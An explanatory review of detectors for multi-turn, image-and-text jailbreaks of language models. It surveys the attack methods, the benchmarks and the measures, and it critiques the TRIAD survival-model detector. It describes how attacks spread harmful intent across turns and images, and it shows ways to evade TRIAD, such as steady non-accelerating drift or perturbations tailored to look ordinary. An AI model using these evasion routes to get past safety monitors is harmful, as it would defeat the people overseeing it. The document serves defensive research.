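# Predictive defenses against unfamiliar multi-turn, image-and-text attacks on language models

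## The attacks, and what a defense would have to predict

Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train the underlying language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks fit into a single message. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and each turn may look harmless alone. If the target is a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, attackers can also put part of the request in an image. Besides refusal training, the usual protection is a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. A predictive defense is meant to raise an alarm before a multi-turn attack succeeds, even if its builders had no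 examples of that type of attack.

In *MTMCS-Bench*, a collection of test conversations about pictures, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a conversation about a photograph of people near the edge of a cliff. The user asks what the person in the red jacket is doing, then how the people's distances from the edge compare, and finally which part of the rock might fail under weight. A worried parent could send any of these messages, but in sequence and next to that photograph, they suggest that someone wants to cause an accident. The harmless version has the same first two questions and then asks what safety equipment hikers need there. The researchers threw out every candidate conversation in which a single turn was unsafe by itself.

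A stateless detector computes a score s_t = f(x_t) from the current turn x_t alone and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If f scores each of the cliff questions below the threshold, they raise no alarm, however long the conversation runs. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag harmless conversations that contain the same questions. A stateful detector computes its score from all the turns so far, s_t = f(x_1, …, x_t), so the third question can count for more because of the two before it.

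Most guardrails are stateless. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers are built for single turns and cannot use the conversation history. *DeepContext* (2026) reports that two widely used guardrails, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3, classify single exchanges well but do not connect a harmless-looking opening with what it later leads to. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *LLaVAShield* that Llama Guard 4 does accept several turns and several images, but they too judge it insufficient for complex conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) observes that much of the field's evaluation also still scores single turns, although real products involve whole conversations.

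*SpecGuard* (2026) says that in multi-turn attacks the malicious intent "resides in no single message". An experiment in *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, supports this. It compared three ways of making the same harmful requests. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a direct request succeeded in 12 percent of attempts. Rephrasing the request after each refusal raised that to 18 percent. A conversation of similar length that began with safe, related topics and approached the request gradually succeeded in 71 percent. The three other models tested showed the same pattern. Much of the attack's success therefore depends on how the turns are arranged, which is information that a stateless detector discards.

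A stateful detector that sees only one conversation can still miss an attack spread across several, just as a single-turn detector can miss one spread across turns. The attacker divides a goal among separate conversations, each of which looks innocent, and combines the answers elsewhere. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors by whether they can observe the current turn, a full session, or several linked sessions.

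### How images enter

The simplest way to use an image in an attack is to put the text of the request in it. A filter that reads only typed text then misses the request, but the model can still read it in the picture. Models' own safety training also seems weaker against requests in images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 samples in which the researchers gave three vision-language models a short safety instruction in text. Harmful requests still succeeded more often in images than as typed text against all three models, though the gap varied widely. The success rate rose from 0 to 51.5 percent for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3 to 39.2 percent for R1-OneVision, and from 2 to 21 percent for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

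Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested whether suspicious pictures could be screened out by their appearance, using composite pictures made of many tiles. Two simple measures of how much information a tile holds did not reliably separate the attack tiles from ordinary photographs of the same size. On most of the models in the study, a bare harmful question rarely worked, with or without an unrelated harmless picture, but the attack images raised the success rate substantially.

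Attackers can also calculate small changes to an image's pixels that push the model toward compliance and that a person may not notice. These attacks can succeed often, but Chen and colleagues note that they need more access to the model than an ordinary user has. They are therefore a greater concern for models whose internals anyone can download than for those available only through a company's website.

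Filters struggle most when harmful meaning is split between picture and words, because neither part is harmful alone. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) gives the example of a request for help planning an event, which is harmless until the attached picture shows an urban riot. Several test collections now focus on such combinations. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) lists one that joins safe images and safe instructions into unsafe pairs and another that asks the same question in a safe and an unsafe setting. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts that are unsafe only when image and text are combined. When its developers rewrote the prompts as text alone, the two models they tested misunderstood them less often and gave fewer unsafe answers.

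Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, measured the difficulty by having seventeen models from 2025 and earlier label image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent when the image or the text alone gave a clear signal. It fell to between 20 and 55 percent when a safe image and safe text made an unsafe pair, and the lower part of that range is worse than guessing among three labels. In 34 percent of the errors on joint classification, the model had judged the image and the text correctly on their own, so those errors came from combining the two.

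Conversations that mix images and text combine these problems with those of multi-turn attacks. Huang and colleagues name three traits of such attacks: the user conceals the intent, risk accumulates over the turns, and the risk comes from the image and text together. A filter may handle one trait and still fail when all three are combined. There is also little research on multi-turn attacks that use images. Li and colleagues surveyed 45 attack methods and found that only a small, mixed subset involved images or outside tools.

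### Three senses of "predictive"

Some researchers call a defense predictive when it gives early warning, meaning that it flags an attack before the model complies. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of early warning. The best-known theoretical proposal is TRIAD, from *Surviving the Unseen* (Doohee You, 2026), which estimates a conversation's time to failure much as medical statisticians estimate a patient's survival time.

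The safe and unsafe versions of the cliff conversation are identical through the second turn, so any detector that raises an alarm at that point in the unsafe version must also raise it in the safe one. Early warning without false alarms is possible only where the early turns of attacks differ from those of ordinary conversations. Whether they differ in real attacks has to be measured, and a test set can make the difference larger or smaller than it really is.

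In machine learning, the more common concern is whether a detector recognizes a type of attack that was absent from its training data, regardless of timing. To test this, a researcher trains the detector on all but one type of attack and then tests it on the omitted type.

In its most ambitious sense, prediction means preparing for attacks that do not yet exist. An attack that a researcher leaves out of the training data has still been invented by somebody, and the detector's designer may well have had it in mind. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reduces this reliance on known attacks. Its method simulates the hidden states of a jailbroken model, which are the numbers inside the model while it processes an input, and trains a defense against the simulations. The simulation uses no knowledge of jailbreak strategies, but future attacks may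 not produce hidden states like the simulated ones.

A system can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. A detector trained on thousands of gradually escalating conversations may flag the next one several turns early and still miss an attack that works differently. A filter that reads finished answers may catch harmful content from an entirely unfamiliar attack, but by then the model has already complied. A defense prepared for imagined future attacks could be useless against the ones people actually invent. Anyone evaluating a claim that a defense "predicts novel attacks" therefore needs to ask how early it predicts them and how novel they are.

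### Five levels of novelty

The second question has degrees. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same general method, and with that term five levels can be told apart, according to what separates the test attack from the training data:

1. **New prompts from a known method.** The detector trains on conversations from one automated attack program and meets fresh conversations from the same program.
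2. **A new method in a known family.** It trains on one technique of gradual escalation and meets another.
3. **A new family.** It trains on gradual escalation and meets attacks that cut a task into innocent-looking pieces.
4. **A new combination of modality and turn structure.** It trains on text conversations and on single messages with an image, and meets a long conversation in which images and text share the meaning.
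5. **An adaptive attacker.** It meets someone who knows how it works and changes the attack to avoid it.

Success at level 1 is weak evidence of success at level 3, because a detector can learn the patterns of one attack program, such as recurring phrases, instead of anything general about attacks. Success on simpler inputs doesn't guarantee success at level 4 either. Liu and colleagues concluded from their tests that defenses designed for single-turn jailbreaks transfer poorly to conversations with images. Level 5 differs from the others because the attack responds to the defense, though the attacker's method may be familiar. Doohee You concedes that a patient attacker could avoid TRIAD's closer checks by keeping every step below the threshold that triggers them, and proposes running those checks at intervals regardless.

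The border between levels 2 and 3 depends on who defines the families. Li and colleagues sort attacks along four dimensions and allow one method to fall under several. Even with written definitions, their two reviewers independently agreed on only 40 of the 45 methods and had to discuss the other five. When a study reports success on an "unseen family", readers may want to check how closely that family resembles the ones in the training data.

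### The measures

A small invented example shows how the usual measures fit together. A detector gives each conversation a running risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.5. On five harmless conversations its highest scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Testers also run it on four attacks, at first without letting it interrupt them:

| Attack | Highest score | First alarm | First harmful answer | Detection lead |
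|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | turn 3 | turn 5 | +2 |
| B | 0.80 | turn 5 | turn 4 | −1 |
| C | 0.60 | turn 2 | never | none |
| D | 0.35 | never | turn 6 | none |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here one of five, or 20 percent. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 200,000 false alarms a day, so a useful detector needs a far lower one. It also matters whether a study counts false alarms per turn or per conversation. At a rate of 1 percent per turn, the chance of at least one false alarm in a twenty-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, if the errors are independent.

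Both figures depend on the threshold. If the alarm required a score of 0.75, the false positive rate in the example would drop to zero and recall to 50 percent. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a harmless conversation, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at the low false positive rates a real service would need.

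The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful content. Without a defense it is 75 percent, because A, B and D succeed. If the service ends a conversation at the first alarm, it stops only A in time, and the rate falls to 50 percent. Attack B still counts as detected when recall is calculated, although the alarm comes after the user has the answer.

This is why time is measured as well. The compliance point, c, is the first turn at which the model gives a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues define the detection lead as c − t_det, where t_det is the turn of the first alarm. A lead of zero can still be enough in their setup, because the detector runs after the user's message and before the model's reply. The average lead in the example is half a turn, but this average combines one clear success with one clear failure and excludes C and D. A detector could also maximize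 its lead by raising an alarm at the first turn of every conversation, but its false positive rate would be 100 percent.

All of this depends on how each study defines harm. Yan and colleagues place the compliance point where at least two of three automatic classifiers classify the answer as harmful. *Conf-Guard* identifies the critical turn by the model's reply in one setting and by the intent of the user's message in another, and the turn identified by intent can come earlier. Chen and colleagues use a language model as judge, convert its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and count an attack as successful at 0.5 or above. They estimate that attack success rates differ by roughly 0.10 between judges, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies may reflect the judges more than the defenses.

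### What different kinds of evidence can show

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical argument can cover attacks that nobody has seen, but only if they satisfy its assumptions. TRIAD relies on a mathematical argument; the paper proposes a test protocol but reports no results from it. Some guarantees combine mathematics with data. *Conf-Guard* calibrates its alarm on example conversations, and this kind of guarantee holds as long as new conversations resemble the examples, which may not be true of an unfamiliar attack.

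In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed so they can tell what caused a difference. Holding the rest fixed is hard. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful instruction byte-for-byte identical and measured the images beforehand, but they still found that two of their own earlier comparisons had also changed how visible the instruction was in the picture. Even a well-controlled experiment provides evidence only about the attacks and models it tested. Most experiments on detectors also use about as many attacks as harmless inputs, which is very unlike ordinary traffic.

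Stress tests are designed to make a defense fail, for example by using an adaptive attacker or setting a very strict limit on false alarms. A failure is conclusive for that defense under those conditions. Survival is weaker evidence because a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks.

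Chronological tests come closest to the third sense of "predictive". Researchers train a detector on attacks known before a certain date and test it on attacks that appeared afterwards, so nobody could have tuned it to them. But many new attacks are variations on old ones, so a good result may reflect level 1 or 2. Such a test also covers only one period, when attackers may have had no reason to work around that detector.

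Records from deployed filters reflect real use, including the real proportion of attacks to harmless conversations. They can show how often a filter interrupts people and how much work its alarms create. Recall is much harder to estimate from them, because an attack that the filter missed and nobody reported looks like any other conversation.

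## A survival model of a conversation: how TRIAD works

TRIAD is short for Triple-tier Anomaly Defense. Doohee You, who works in Trust and Safety at Google, published it in a personal capacity in May 2026. The paper contains formulas, an algorithm, two theorems and a testing protocol. It reports no experimental results, so it doesn't show how many attacks TRIAD would catch or how many harmless conversations it would interrupt.

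### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a machine breakdown. In TRIAD the event is the model's first violation of its safety policy. T is the number of the turn at which this happens, which is the same as the compliance point.

The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that a conversation gets past turn t without a violation. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among conversations that have not failed earlier:

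h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt → 0

The condition T ≥ t makes a large difference. Few people die at 100, because few reach that age, but the hazard at that age is very high.

The hazard determines the survival function through S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds). Conversations advance in turns, so TRIAD replaces the integral with a sum over turns. If the hazard were 0.05 at each of ten turns, the probability of getting through all ten without a violation would be exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

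To connect the hazard with things that an observer can measure, TRIAD uses a model that the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t) = h0(t) · exp(β1·Z1(t) + β2·Z2(t) + … + βk·Zk(t))

All subjects share the baseline hazard h0(t). The covariates Z are measurements of one subject, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and each coefficient β sets how strongly a measurement affects the hazard. Covariates multiply the hazard because their weighted sum is in the exponent. *Multi-state models for investigating possible stages leading to bipolar disorder* explains that a one-unit rise in a covariate multiplies the hazard by e^β if the others stay the same. With β = 0.5, a one-unit rise multiplies the hazard by 1.65 and a two-unit rise by 2.72.

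Covariates in a survival model can change over time. *Survival Analysis Part IV*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives the example of a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a patient takes up smoking during a study. In TRIAD, the covariates measure how unusual the conversation has become, and they can change at every turn.

### From messages to numbers

At each turn, TRIAD uses one encoder to convert the user's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and another to do the same for the image. It then joins the two lists end to end so that later steps may be able to detect an odd combination of image and text.

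TRIAD then appends a third list of numbers that describes the user's behavior, mainly its timing. This list is meant to help detect automated attack software. According to the paper, a program sends messages at regular intervals, whatever attack it is running, while people pause irregularly. The paper does not specify which measurements to take. Timing would not help against someone who types an attack by hand, and a program could imitate human pauses. Harmless software also sends regular messages to language models, so regular timing is at best weak evidence of an attack.

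### The trigger

Every turn first goes through an Isolation Forest, a 2008 algorithm for detecting unusual data points. The algorithm takes a sample of ordinary conversation turns, picks a random coordinate of their embeddings and a random value within its range, and splits the sample at that value. It keeps splitting each group in the same way, and the record of the splits forms a tree. A turn that resembles many others needs many splits before it is alone, whereas an unusual one usually needs few.

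The algorithm repeats this with many trees and averages the number of cuts for the turn in question. It converts the average into a score:

S_iso = 2^(−average number of cuts / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the number of turns in the sample, and H(n−1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1). The term c(n) is the expected number of cuts for a typical turn, so a typical turn scores 0.5 and a very isolated one scores close to 1. With the usual sample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A turn that takes 7.6 cuts on average scores 0.6, and one that takes three scores 0.82.

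TRIAD runs the more detailed calculations at a given turn only if the score is above a threshold α. An Isolation Forest suits this first check because it is fast and, as Liu, Ting and Zhou reported in *Isolation Forest*, works even when the training set contains no anomalies. An operator could therefore train the trigger on ordinary conversations alone.

There is also reason to doubt the choice, because embeddings have many coordinates, and random cuts can lose their power to discriminate when many coordinates are independent. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) measured this on artificial data. The spread of Isolation Forest scores relative to their mean fell from 0.103 with one coordinate to 0.018 with 10,000. With 10,000 coordinates, a point's score hardly depended on its distance from the center of the data. Points in such a space all lie at roughly the same distance from the center, so random cuts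 isolate them after roughly the same number of steps. However, the coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions, and Liu, Ting and Zhou found that their method coped well with many irrelevant coordinates. The TRIAD paper does not measure how badly the problem affects TRIAD.

The second doubt concerns images and text that are dangerous only in combination. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) points out that each cut in a standard Isolation Forest uses a single coordinate. If a photograph and the question about it are each ordinary, the pair may not stand out on any single coordinate, and the trees may take as long to isolate it as any other pair. Joint analysis takes place only when the trigger fires, so the attacks that most need it may be the ones the trigger is most likely to miss.

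### Distance from ordinary conversation

After the trigger fires, TRIAD calculates how far the turn lies from the average of ordinary conversation. A plain distance would be misleading because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step that is routine in one direction can be extraordinary in another. A covariance matrix Σ records these differences. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ corrects the distance for these differences, since it amounts to dividing by the variance in each direction.

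This inverse does not exist when there are too few examples. A set of n examples can vary around its average in at most n − 1 independent directions. If an operator had 500 example turns with 1,280 coordinates each, the examples would not vary in at least 781 independent directions. The estimated variance in those directions would be zero, and computing the inverse would require dividing by it.

More data prevents the division by zero, but the usual estimate still exaggerates the largest variances and understates the smallest, as Ledoit and Wolf (2004) show in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. Inverting the matrix magnifies the second error in particular, because a variance estimated too close to zero makes the distance far too large.

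Their remedy, called shrinkage, is to mix the estimate with a much simpler matrix in which every direction has the same variance:

Σ_LW = (1 − λ)Σ + λ · (average variance) · I

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf derive the weight that minimizes the expected squared error and show how to estimate it from the data. The noisier the original estimate, the larger the weight. Suppose two directions have estimated variances of 2 and 0, and λ is 0.2. The average variance is 1, so the new variances are 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Neither is zero, so the matrix now has an inverse.

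TRIAD uses that inverse to compute the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((V − μ)ᵀ Σ_LW⁻¹ (V − μ))

V is the list of numbers for the current turn and μ is the average over ordinary turns. In the example above, a step of length 1 gives a distance of 0.75 in the direction where the data varied and 2.24 in the direction where it did not.

The Mahalanobis distance can detect unusual combinations that the trigger may overlook. Take one text coordinate and one image coordinate that usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A turn in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of only 1.5. If one is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is remarkable by itself. (These figures leave out shrinkage, which would narrow the gap.)

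Shrinkage has side effects that matter for unfamiliar attacks. In directions where ordinary conversations never varied, the variance in the formula comes entirely from λ and the average, so it is the same for all of them. TRIAD can therefore detect that a turn is new, but the data give no evidence of how alarming that kind of newness is. Shrinkage also makes the distance depend on units. If the behavioral data included pauses in milliseconds, their huge variance would dominate the average, and shrinkage would inflate the variance of the embedding coordinates until they hardly affected the distance. Rescaling all coordinates beforehand would solve this, but the paper does not include that step.

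A large distance also means only that a turn is unlike the reference conversations. A user who asks about medieval shipbuilding with a photograph of a rare tool may be far from the average, while the cliff conversation described earlier consists of ordinary questions about an ordinary photograph. To tell the two apart, TRIAD uses how the distance changes over time.

### Acceleration and belief

The acceleration a(t) compares the latest change in distance with the change before it:

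a(t) = D(t) − 2D(t−1) + D(t−2)

If the distance grows from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.5, the first change is 0.5 and the second is 1, so the acceleration is 0.5. You's reasoning is that someone exploring a new subject moves away from familiar ground and then settles down, so the acceleration falls to zero or below. An attacker has to keep pushing the conversation further away, so the acceleration should stay positive. The design depends on attackers speeding up, because a conversation that moves away by the same amount at every turn has an acceleration of zero. One of the paper's two theorems is supposed to establish that attackers do speed up.

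TRIAD also estimates the probability that the user is malicious, and updates it after each turn. It uses a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a state that can't be observed directly from a sequence of evidence. Here the hidden state is either "safe" or "malicious", and the probability after one turn becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the probability of "malicious" is 5 percent, and the next turn is four times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. The probability rises to 17 percent, and a second such turn raises it to 46 percent. (This arithmetic ignores changes in the user's state between turns, which a full hidden Markov model would allow for.) As a result, one strange message should not be enough to block a user, but the evidence from several should add up.

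The paper does not give the probabilities that such a calculation needs, namely how often users switch between the two states and what distances to expect from a malicious user.

### The alarm, with an example

The last step puts the measurements into the Cox model:

h(t) = h0(t) · exp(β1·D(t) + β2·S_iso(t) + γ·a(t))

TRIAD raises an alarm and ends the session if the hazard, or overall risk, exceeds a threshold and the acceleration is positive. The acceleration condition is meant to avoid ending sessions for users who have moved far from the average but are no longer moving away from it.

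The following numbers are invented because the paper gives no values for the coefficients or thresholds. The distances over four turns are 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The baseline hazard is 0.01, the anomaly score is 0.6 throughout, and the trigger fires on every turn. The coefficients are 0.5 for distance, 1 for the anomaly score and 1 for acceleration. The acceleration formula needs two earlier distances, so the table uses zero for the first two turns.

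| Turn | Distance D | Acceleration a | Exponent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | none | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1.5 | none | 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.35 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.10 | 0.22 |

The alarm comes at turn 4 with a threshold of 0.2, but at turn 3 with a threshold of 0.1, because the unrounded hazard at turn 3 is 0.105. The acceleration is the same at both turns, so the hazard increases only because the distance rises by 1.5, which multiplies the hazard by e^0.75, or about 2.1. TRIAD cannot raise an alarm at turn 1 or 2 under this rule, so it would miss any attack that succeeds that quickly.

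With real data in 1,000 dimensions, a typical ordinary point has a Mahalanobis distance of about 32 if the covariance estimate is accurate. A coefficient of 0.5 would then multiply the hazard by several million before anything unusual had happened, so an operator would have to use much smaller coefficients or rescale the distance.

A harmless user who changes the subject once can trigger the alarm. If the distances are 1, 1, 3 and 3 and everything else is as before, the acceleration at turn 3 is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. This raises the hazard to 0.60, nearly three times the highest value in the first example, and the alarm ends the conversation. At turn 4 the acceleration would have been −2 and the hazard 0.01, but the session is already over. Other coefficients would give different results, but any sudden jump from a stable position produces a positive acceleration at first. The running belief is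 supposed to prevent this kind of false alarm.

### Gaps in the specification

The algorithm, however, updates the belief just before computing the hazard and then never uses it. The hazard formula does not include the belief, and the alarm rule uses only the hazard and the acceleration. An engineer could add the belief as another covariate or require it to exceed its own threshold, but either change would create a different detector with different error rates.

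The update also happens only at turns that set off the trigger, so if a user sends one strange message and then returns to ordinary conversation, the ordinary turns don't change the belief. They should lower it, because You introduces the belief to allow for people who stray from a topic and come back.

Without the belief, TRIAD is a stateful detector whose decision depends on at most three turns, even if an attack takes twenty. The embeddings represent the current message and image, not the conversation so far, and the trigger evaluates the current turn alone. Earlier turns affect the alarm only through the two previous distances used to calculate the acceleration. In the cliff conversation, where no turn is unusual by itself, the trigger would probably never fire. You's proposal to run the detailed checks at intervals, even when the trigger doesn't fire, would help only if one of those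 checks found a large and accelerating distance.

Even those two previous distances may be missing, because TRIAD calculates a distance only when the trigger fires, while the acceleration requires distances from three consecutive turns. Suppose the trigger had skipped turn 2 in the first example. Calculating the missing distance afterward would keep the hazard at turn 3 at 0.10, reusing the distance from turn 1 would raise it to 0.29, and treating the missing value as zero would raise it to 2.1. The paper does not specify which method to use. Missing distances also affect how an operator would fit the model, because, as *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and survival data* notes in a medical setting, a Cox model with changing covariates assumes a measurement at every time an event occurs.

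TRIAD could calculate the distance at every turn and do without the trigger, which would also remove the risk that the trigger misses an attack. The paper justifies the trigger on the grounds that inverting a large matrix at every turn takes too much computation, but its own analysis places the inversion in a preparatory phase. The computation left for each turn grows with the square of the number of coordinates. For 1,280 coordinates, that is about 1.6 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what a large language model needs to produce a single word.

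The need for recorded failures is harder to get around. You presents TRIAD as a defense that does not rely on known attack signatures. That is true of the Isolation Forest, the average and the covariance matrix, all of which an operator can calculate from ordinary conversations. The coefficients of the Cox model are another matter. Statisticians choose them by maximizing a quantity called the partial likelihood:

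L(β) = product over all failures i of exp(β·Z_i) / Σ_j exp(β·Z_j)

The sum in the denominator covers every conversation that was still free of violations just before failure i, including the one that then failed. Each factor is the model's probability that this conversation would be the one to fail. Suppose three conversations reach turn 4 with distances of 4, 1 and 1, and the first one fails. If the coefficient on distance is 0, the probability of that outcome is one third. If the coefficient is 0.5, the probability is 69 percent, so this failure is evidence for a positive coefficient.

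Conversations that end without a violation still contribute to the denominators. *DeepSurv*, a 2018 paper on survival models that You cites, calls such cases censored, because nobody knows whether another turn would have brought a failure. But the product includes a factor only for each observed failure, as the version of the formula in *CoxKAN* shows. If a data set has no failures, the product has no factors, and every set of coefficients fits equally well.

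An operator would therefore need records of conversations in which a model broke its rules, including the turn at which it did so. Those records would come from known attacks, so the coefficients would reflect how quickly those attacks move away from ordinary conversation. They might not suit an attack from a new family, a problem that any trained detector faces. An operator could set the coefficients by hand without recorded failures, but the hazard would then be a risk score on an arbitrary scale, not an estimate of how often conversations fail.

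The word "predictive" raises another problem, because the hazard describes only the current turn. To estimate how many turns remain, TRIAD would also have to forecast the distances at future turns, which it does not model. Statisticians distinguish external covariates, such as the calendar date, from internal ones, such as blood pressure, which the subject generates and the event can influence. Distances in a conversation are internal, because what the user writes next depends on how the model has just answered. The usual relationship between the hazard and the survival function does not hold for internal covariates, according to *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data*.

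In the first example, adding up the four hazards gives a survival probability of 67 percent, but this calculation requires all four distances, so it is impossible at turn 1. The paper's survival formula omits the acceleration term that its hazard formula includes, and without that term the probability is 77 percent. The algorithm never calculates a survival probability or a time to failure. It issues a warning about the current turn, which can still be early if the model has not yet complied.

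### The proposed test

The paper omits benchmark results on the grounds that they depend on particular models and soon go out of date. It sets out a test protocol instead. A tester first collects embeddings from ordinary conversations and uses them to calculate the average, the covariance matrix and the normal range of anomaly scores. The tester then simulates an attack by adding a little noise to the image or text embeddings each turn, in a direction unrelated to ordinary variation. Each addition must be small enough to pass a standard single-turn filter. TRIAD passes if the single-turn filter misses the simulated attack while the acceleration stays positive and the survival probability falls toward zero before the session ends. The paper also asks testers to check that the calculations are fast enough for live use.

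This procedure would show whether the formulas respond to drift as intended, but it would reveal much less about attacks. Noise in an embedding is not a message that a language model has to answer, so the test has no compliance point from which to measure a detection lead. The result also depends on how the tester increases the noise. If the noise grows by the same amount at every turn, the distance eventually grows almost evenly and the acceleration shrinks toward zero, but the acceleration can remain clearly positive if each addition is larger than the last.

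The protocol does not require a false positive rate either. Its three steps do not include harmless conversations that change the subject or explore unusual ideas, although the acceleration is mainly meant to tell these apart from attacks. A more informative test would run TRIAD on real multi-turn attacks against a working model, and on harmless conversations that move just as far from the average.

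## What the mathematics proves about unseen attacks

TRIAD's claim to stop unfamiliar attacks depends on two theorems. The first is meant to show that the estimated survival probability must collapse if an attack goes on long enough, and the second is meant to show that attackers keep accelerating away from ordinary conversation. Both proofs have gaps, and simple numerical examples contradict the second theorem. Other researchers have proved more general limits on detectors and filters. Those results hold under their stated assumptions, but they still allow much useful detection.

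### The limit on an attack's length

The first theorem concerns an attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image embedding at every turn. It assumes that the perturbation is large enough to push the model toward a harmful answer and is orthogonal to the text embeddings, so it leaves the text coordinates unchanged. Under these assumptions, the total hazard keeps growing, and the survival probability drops below any chosen limit τ after finitely many turns.

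The proof starts by comparing the Mahalanobis distance with and without the perturbation. Let u = V − μ be the turn's original deviation from the average, and let d be the perturbation with zeros in every coordinate that does not belong to the image. Then

D_new² = D_old² + 2dᵀΣ_LW⁻¹u + dᵀΣ_LW⁻¹d

Shrinkage guarantees that the last term is positive. You concludes that the squared distance must rise by at least a fixed multiple of the perturbation's squared length. This does not follow, because the middle term can be negative. For example, if a single image coordinate has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a current value of 2, a perturbation of −1 contributes −4 through the middle term and +1 through the last. The squared distance falls from 4 to 1, so the perturbed image looks more ordinary than the original. Orthogonality to the text does not prevent this, because u also includes the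 image's own deviation from the average.

The argument does work on average for undirected noise. Applying the same perturbation to many ordinary images would make the positive and negative middle terms cancel, so the average squared distance would rise. But an attacker who knows the detector can choose a perturbation to suit a particular image. The paper's proposed test would probably not reveal this difference, because it adds noise in a direction unrelated to ordinary variation.

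The rest of the proof adds up the hazards of all the turns. You argues that the sum grows without limit during an attack, so the survival probability approaches zero. With a constant baseline hazard, this is true of both attacks and harmless conversations. Suppose the baseline is 0.01 and the exponent in the Cox model is 1 in a harmless conversation and 2 in an attack. The hazards are then 0.027 and 0.074 per turn. The survival probability falls to one half after about 25 turns in the harmless conversation and about 9 in the attack, and it drops below 1 percent at turns 170 and 63. The theorem's finite limit exists in both cases, so its existence does not distinguish an attack from a harmless conversation.

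If the baseline hazard shrinks over time, the limit may not exist. With a baseline of 0.01/t², an endless attack with an exponent of 2 has a total hazard of only 0.12, so the survival probability never drops below 88 percent. The paper does not rule out such a baseline.

TRIAD's alarm depends on the current hazard and the acceleration, so a falling survival probability would not trigger it. In the example with a constant baseline, the attack's hazard stays at 0.074, so an alarm threshold of 0.2 would never catch it, even though the theorem's conclusion holds. A useful guarantee would limit both the delay before an alarm in an attack and the rate of false alarms in harmless conversations. Statisticians have proved such limits for CUSUM, a method of detecting changes in a stream of data.

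### The claim that attackers accelerate

The second theorem assumes that a harmless user who explores a new subject eventually settles near a new point, while an attacker must keep moving by at least a fixed amount each turn. It concludes that the harmless user's acceleration falls to zero or below and that the attacker's always exceeds a positive lower bound.

An attacker who moves steadily away from the average, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on successive turns, satisfies the assumption. The acceleration is 3 − 2·2 + 1 = 0 at the third turn and 4 − 2·3 + 2 = 0 at the fourth. Since the alarm requires positive acceleration, TRIAD would never stop this attack, however far it went.

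The error is in the last step of the proof, which splits the acceleration into two parts:

D″ = V′ᵀHV′ + ∇D·V″

V′ is the conversation's velocity and V″ is the change in that velocity. The gradient ∇D gives the direction in which the distance grows fastest, and the matrix H describes how the distance function curves. The curvature part is never negative, but it is zero when the conversation moves straight away from the average. The gradient part is zero at constant velocity and becomes negative if an attacker moving away slows down. You's argument relies on "continuously added drift tension" to keep the sum from turning negative, but the paper does not define this tension. Even if the sum never turned negative, it could still be zero, so this would not establish a positive lower bound.

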